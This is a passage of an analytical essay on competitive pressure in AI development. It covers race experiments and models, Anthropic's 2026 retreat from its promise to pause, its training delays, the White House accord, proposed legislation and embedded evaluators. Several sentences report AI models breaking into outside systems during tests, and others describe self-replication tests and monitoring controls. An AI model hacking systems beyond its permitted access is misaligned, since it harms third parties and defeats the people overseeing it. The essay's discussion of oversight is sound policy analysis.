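Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. For example, a player whose rival chose Safe earned 2.4 points by choosing Unsafe, instead of 1.

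Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

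Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, they did so 64% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

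The rules may explain why the higher risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points, so even at the highest risk, a single unsafe round is well worth taking against a rival who always plays Safe.

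After the two predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.9 (a coefficient of 0.64), which would take someone from playing Unsafe half the time to about 66% of the time. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effect was smaller, a factor of about 1.3, and just missed statistical significance.

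Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each participant's first move, and not significant when it did not. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe were slightly lower the further behind they were.

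The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The patterns also can't show that a rival's move caused the response, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

The stakes were also small, since participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no say. A real developer might be more careful than these participants because the harm could be much greater, or less careful because other people would bear most of it.

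Still, the participants were anonymous strangers with no reason to dislike each other, and they chose the unsafe option more than half the time. If they were really responding to their rival's moves, a careful developer could become less careful without any change in its values. Restraint could also spread this way, because participants were more likely to play Safe after their rival had done so.

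AI systems are a poor substitute for human players in such experiments, at least for now. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. A model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the score, and rewording the description of the game could change its choices. Models that played Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents.

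### When rivals make each other safer

Competition has the opposite effect when a careless company bears the harm from its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for extra safety training.

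An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. That gain is partly the other agencies' loss, so the industry as a whole would make more profit if everyone spent less on safety. Competition leads them to spend more. In Tsoy's model, the value of a cost saving to one firm exceeds its value to the industry by the factor

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If the cost of accidents also halves whenever the amount of safety training doubles, each firm buys about 50% more training than would be best for the industry's profits.

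However, competition doesn't always raise the total, because it also reduces profits, which gives each firm less reason to invest. The company that supplies the AI model may also spend too little, because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with its customers.

Tsoy's result depends on conditions that the earlier race models lack: the firm that causes an accident bears the cost, accidents are frequent enough to affect profits, and safety training neither slows a firm down nor makes its product less useful. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model therefore suits the everyday failures of a chatbot, as Yann LeCun's comparison with aircraft does, but gives little reason for reassurance about a disaster that would end the competition for everyone.

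Rivals may hold back from a disaster that would ruin them both, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models two companies that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what this research can handle, both face a growing risk of losing everything.

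Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 4% a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed of racing. If the companies slow to the pace of the research, their profits grow by only 2% a year. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant once they go beyond safe limits, slowing down together is better for both if racing brings a risk of disaster above 2% a year. Each company may still be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the companies race, at intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk only holding back is stable.

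This is more hopeful than *Racing to the Precipice*, largely because the companies can watch each other and respond, whereas the teams in the older model choose their safety level only once. Openness therefore helps in this model. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The companies in this model have no good intentions, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the harm to the rest of society. Such a company would be willing to slow down at a lower level of risk. Restraint also requires each company to believe that the risk is high, and competitors in a real race may disagree about that.

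### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses a race in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

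Some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and their warnings may be sincere. If one company's withdrawal would barely change the danger, even a sincere leader may decide to stay in the race and ask for rules that bind everyone.

A company might have more influence by publicly committing to caution. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convince the others that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off.

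Such a commitment could also reduce the risk in the two-team race. When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the rival's enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is normally 80%. If the leader could bind itself to complete safety before the race, the rival would need to cut its own safety only to just under 0.8 to win, and the risk would fall to about 20%. The leader would have to accept losing, which is worthwhile only if its own enmity is below 0.75. The rival would also have to believe that the leader would keep its word even when it was about to lose.

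## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what became of it

Anthropic publicly promised in September 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends on what its competitors do.

If any competitor could stay careful under pressure, Anthropic would be a likely candidate. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Personal conflicts also played a part. The new company had a safety team before it had a product. But from the start, its founders also sincerely believed that a rival's victory would be much worse than their own, which is close to what race models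 call enmity.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, hoped that a company building AI carefully would make its competitors more careful too. He calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. They may also have to match its responsible practices to attract the best researchers, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

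Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he believes a leading company can pull others upward with more force, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The strategy therefore reduces the danger only if the good example outweighs the extra speed. Suppose that the risk of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its example removes a quarter of this, leaving 15%. If the faster pace then raises the risk by a third, it is back at 20%. In general, if the example removes a fraction b of the risk and the faster pace multiplies the rest by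 1 + a, the company makes the world safer only when

(1 − b)(1 + a) < 1.

There are no good estimates of a or b, but some evidence suggests that the example had an effect. Within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, adds that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because it borrowed the framework from Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals, and the British government was promoting a similar idea at the time.

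Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei himself writes in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

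### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic (2023) called its promise a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at higher levels were more dangerous and required stricter precautions.

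The company placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk that somebody could deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model against theft by criminals and other attackers without a government's resources. It also promised not to release the model until experts had tried hard, and failed, to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

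In its scaling policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the required precautions. A dangerous model would therefore not trigger a pause if the precautions were ready. Anthropic hoped the commitment would motivate its staff to solve safety problems, because they would have to solve them to keep building. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

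In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge how much danger a model added by comparison with a world that had no other advanced AI systems. It therefore could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. In the two-team race, this amounts to promising complete safety however close the rival is.

The promise never faced that test. Anthropic's account of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no pause. In May 2025 the company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, although it was not certain its models needed them, and later said the cost had been reasonable. Because of the policy, it had built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical questions. A public promise can evidently lead a company to do safety work when it can afford to and no rival forces it to choose between safety and keeping up.

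### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It also lengthened the normal interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and stopped treating a model's early ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, the month it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

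The company published a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. A thorough test every six months may well be better than a hurried one every three. The same revisions also added new danger thresholds and more internal checks. But all four changes made the policy easier for the company to comply with, and the company made them itself. Its board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

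Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the central promise, a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### What the 2026 version removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved its strictest standards into the recommendations, and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix lists what it still promises for its most capable models:

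| Anthropic's safeguards fall short, and | Promise in 2023 | Promise in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| it is clearly ahead of every competitor | Pause or delay | Delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| all its close competitors can show strong safety | Pause or delay | Delay until it matches them |
| a close competitor is careless | Pause or delay | No promise to delay |

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it is in a close race with a careless rival, the situation in which, according to race models, developers are most tempted to cut safety. It can still choose to pause then, as it made clearer in an April revision.

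In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it described as public targets, not hard commitments. Outsiders got more information about the company's decisions but lost a rule they could hold it to.

### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic's central argument was that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those others would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

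This argument has some force, but every company in a race can make it. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The argument's conclusion also depends on how rivals respond. In the two-team race, a leader bound to complete safety may lose but still makes a disaster much less likely, because the rival can win without cutting as many precautions. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that a real competitor would become more careful.

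The company also found it harder than expected to establish how risky its models were. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company can hardly keep a promise to stop at a threshold if it can't tell when it has crossed it. It also can't use the crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act, which had been part of Anthropic's plan.

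The precautions for later levels might also have been impossible for one company to take alone. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody could yet protect a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit and chose to admit the problem instead.

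Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless saw a broken commitment. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why another company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. If Anthropic can raise other companies' standards by example, it may also lower them. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat that included military work, which several companies had once broadly prohibited. The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic's change caused any of this.

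### Crossing the threshold in November

Anthropic kept a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies when a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. In April the company clarified that the rate of progress in AI capabilities has to double. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

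In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers, who had examined internal data and interviewed staff, believed that much of the increase came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This estimate alone doesn't show that Anthropic had met the threshold, because it covers only some kinds of task and uses a different starting period. But on 10 November, in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

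When the threshold is met, the 2026 policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review, but it does not require a pause. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much harder to meet. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor even the most powerful governments could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

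Under the 2025 version, the company would have had to have adequate safeguards in place or stop. Nobody can say which would have happened, because the company had left the safeguards for later levels largely undefined. The remaining promises to delay probably didn't apply in November, since they apply only if the company has a clear lead or there is strong evidence that every close competitor is safe. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

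### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic did slow down, though no published rule forced it to. Amodei had begun arguing for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems during tests. He dismisses the pauses proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought that by 2026, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

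The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Amodei first committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the further steps he announced on 30 November. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. It had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety progress was unsatisfactory. It had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei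 said no incident had prompted the delay.

The company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that even a company known for caution had left a lot of security work undone while moving at full speed.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes it as experimental and says that it applies only to models that "advance the frontier". Suppose that Anthropic trains such a model every six months. The effect on that schedule would be at most:

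| Delay | Extra time on a six-month schedule |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 8% |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 23% |
| 60-day wait | 33% |
| 90-day wait | 49% |

The real effect of a waiting period would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. The six-week delay also happens only once, unless the company repeats or extends it. Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project takes at least 50% longer, which on this schedule would mean at least three extra months for every model. Amodei's steps add far less time than that, though they come on top of any safety work already scheduled.

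Six weeks may still be a long delay for a company in a race. It is nearly half the lead over a competitor that is three months behind. Investors did not seem alarmed, however. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that shareholders would punish a company for a delay this long.

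### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its promises and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

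*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, as saying that its members "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. One faction's interests are unlikely to explain a statement with such varied signatories. But people who disagree about whether AI should go faster or slower can't all want the same thing from Anthropic, and some signatories run AI companies of their own.

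The Center is right that Anthropic weakened its promises, and it specifically cites the removal of the commitment to pause. Saying Anthropic did this "quietly" is less fair, since the company announced that change and published its reasons the same day. The charge about self-improving AI is the strongest, because Anthropic warned of the danger in the same month that it told investors it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

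Whether Anthropic is "safe" also depends on what it is compared with. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, ranked it first of nine companies in its 2026 AI Safety Index but gave it only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement, which is consistent with the ranking because the most careful company in an industry may still not be careful enough.

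Amodei admits many mistakes but says that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He made the case in more detail in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both sides' evidence. Amodei's examples include:

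- supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular;
- strict filters against biological weapons;
- delaying its Mythos model;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- a clash with the US Department of War.

Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the abandoned promise to pause. He also cites Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answers that the spending was ordinary business from before his call to slow down, and that the company needed a more flexible policy. He concedes the company could have handled the comment better. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices had serious downsides, but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

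Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but they don't validate its strategy as a whole, because that would require knowing how fast and how carefully the rest of the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

### Weak intentions, or good ones under pressure?

Anthropic might have dropped its promise to pause because its intentions were weak and the promise was inconvenient, or because it meant well and believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe. The decision looks the same from outside in either case, so it is weak evidence about the company's intentions.

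A piece of evidence helps only if one kind of company would be more likely to produce it:

odds of good intentions afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence with good intentions ÷ chance of it with weak ones).

For example, suppose that 90% of well-meaning companies would publish a safety report, but so would 75% of companies that mainly wanted good publicity. Seeing a report multiplies the odds that a company is well-meaning by only 1.2, which raises an even chance to 55%. Suppose also that 40% of well-meaning companies would make some expensive choice that nobody was likely to notice, but only 5% of the others would. Learning of that choice multiplies the odds by 8, which raises an even chance to 89%.

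If responsible behaviour attracts researchers and customers, as Amodei says, a company that cares only about money also has a reason to behave responsibly. The better this "race to the top" works, the less anyone can infer about Anthropic's motives from its good conduct. That uncertainty will matter when safety stops being profitable, though it may not matter much before then.

Leaders of AI companies say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is unsure whether that can justify building such a dangerous technology. But he argues that anyone who takes on the task has an even greater duty to do everything possible "to change the circumstances". By that standard, Amodei's calls for a slowdown and for binding laws count in Anthropic's favour, but the company's attempt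 to limit state laws, in a draft bill it gave to Congress, counts against it.

The delay to pretraining will provide more direct evidence in January. Anthropic will decide for itself whether its progress is satisfactory, so outsiders will learn little from a decision to start training unless they know what standard it used. Embedded evaluators could find out whether the company set a standard in advance and whether it lowered it as the date approached. A longer wait before new models help build the next ones would also be informative, particularly if a competitor were catching up.

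Anthropic said it gave up its promise to pause because others might not stop when it did. A rule that bound every frontier lab would be the clearest test of that explanation. Since competitors would also have to stop, a company that meant what it said would accept the strict standards it now only recommends, while one with weaker intentions would need a new reason to object.

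## Rules for everyone: the White House accord and the proposed US law

Two attempts to set common rules for the frontier labs came in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined a proposed US law that would require much more and bind every frontier company.

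### Four layers of checks

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's new name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up:

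1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

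Most of this is assurance, meaning it shows only whether a company's controls work as intended. A team that checked the controls might well have noticed that the machines in Anthropic's hacking tests had an open internet connection. But the four layers set no level of safety that the controls have to reach.

A signatory that skips a layer breaks no new law, though existing law might allow customers or investors to sue over a false promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The board committee is supposed to correct failures, but nobody outside the company can force it to. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary which objected that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Even directors with strong morals would have to decide what to do when a careful fix takes two months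 and a rival is one month behind.

The case for self-policing also weakened on the day of the signing. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had seen the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

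### Five principles for a law

Amodei thinks that a law needs at least five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
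- Embedded evaluators would work inside the labs.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one.
- A qualified agency would block models that reached a threshold of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh says the power to block training is close to requiring a licence to train. An aircraft needs certification only before it carries passengers, but Amodei's rules would apply earlier because an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

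Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Labs would raise these limits only as they proved that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Their plan is therefore closer in form to the accord than to Amodei's law.

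| Question | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the least careful developer? | Only if that developer signed | Yes, if it is at or near the frontier and under US jurisdiction |
| Who checks? | The company, its board and an outside auditor | Embedded evaluators, and agencies or testers they license |
| Who pays the safety cost? | The signatories | Every company the law covers |
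| What follows an honest failure? | The board should see that the company fixes it | The government could block the model, and courts could award damages for carelessness |

### Rules that giants can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small companies that customise models can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 billion spends 0.02% of it, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20%.

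Amodei proposes covering only companies at or near the frontier, but it is hard to define which companies those are. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected in October to an Anthropic-written draft bill that would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years. Lawmakers could avoid this by regularly raising the threshold or basing it on what the best models can do.

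Exempting small developers leaves a gap, however, because the least careful developer may be one that frontier laws don't cover. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

A law can favour the leading company and still help its rivals. In the two-team race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.4. If a law made both teams completely safe, the precautions would slow them equally and the leader would still win. The value of the race would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the laggard. The model leaves out the cost of compliance, so it doesn't address Sacks's point about start-ups. But it shows that a leader's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule harms everyone else.

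Other parts of Amodei's outline would not suit a company that wants protection. Lotz reports that he argues federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. But Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have limited what states could do.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

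Sacks's small companies usually start from a model that a large developer has built. A government could regulate only the businesses that adapt the model for hospitals, banks or schools, and not the developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, analyses that choice with a game in which a developer and an adapter share the revenue from a product. In this game, a weak safety standard that binds only the adapter can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

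A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each unit of safety earns the developer 8 and the adapter 8, because customers value it, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company then adds 4 units, because a fifth would cost it more than it earns. The product has 8 units in total, and each company makes 8 × 8 − 16 = 48.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
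|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 48 |
| Adapter must bring the product to 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 56 | 7 |
| Developer must add 5, and the product must reach 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 55 |

The standard of 7 backfires, even though the product already exceeds it. Knowing that the adapter has to reach 7 whatever happens, the developer stops paying for safety. The adapter still makes a small profit and stays in business.

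In general, let g be what the developer would add without a rule, d what the adapter would add, and θ the standard. The developer does better by adding nothing when

2gθ > 2g(g + d) − g², or θ > d + g/2.

Safety therefore falls when the standard lies between d + g/2 and d + g (6 and 8 in the example). A standard below 6 changes nothing. A much higher standard that bound only the adapter would drive it out of business.

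In the last row, both companies are safer and richer because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues find the same in their fuller model, where the companies also choose how well the product performs and bargain over the revenue. Their result supports placing duties on the developers of frontier models, as Amodei proposes, though not on them alone. It also depends on a regulator being able to measure safety, which is a large assumption for AI.

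### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's model for the embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Without waiting for a law, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

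Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. That is a clear improvement on the contract for METR's review of the summer risk report, which gave the company a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, and the company's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR does.

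OpenAI spread the work more widely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much the right to redact matters. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may be sincere, since publishing a faster way to build AI would make the race worse, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. METR was at least able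 to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Outside access had already corrected the public picture of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was not false, but it suggested more distance from the threshold than the company's own figures did, which only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

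In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not do the job of a bank supervisor because it had too few staff, its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The October agreement has since addressed part of the complaint about publication, but it doesn't give METR power to order anything. Six people also can't read much of the output of a company that runs hundreds of millions of AI tasks, so they depend on knowing where to look.

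A law could add the missing authority by guaranteeing access and sending evaluators' findings to a regulator who can stop a training run. The regulator could also see material withheld from the public, so redactions would be less worrying. But a regulator might not use its authority. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that its own supervisors had identified problems but not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

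Dave Karpf objects to companies policing themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He proposes regulation that changes what is profitable. His objection is strong against the accord, but weaker against the November outline, which would put an agency in charge, provided that the companies don't also write the agency's standards.

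### Who bears the cost

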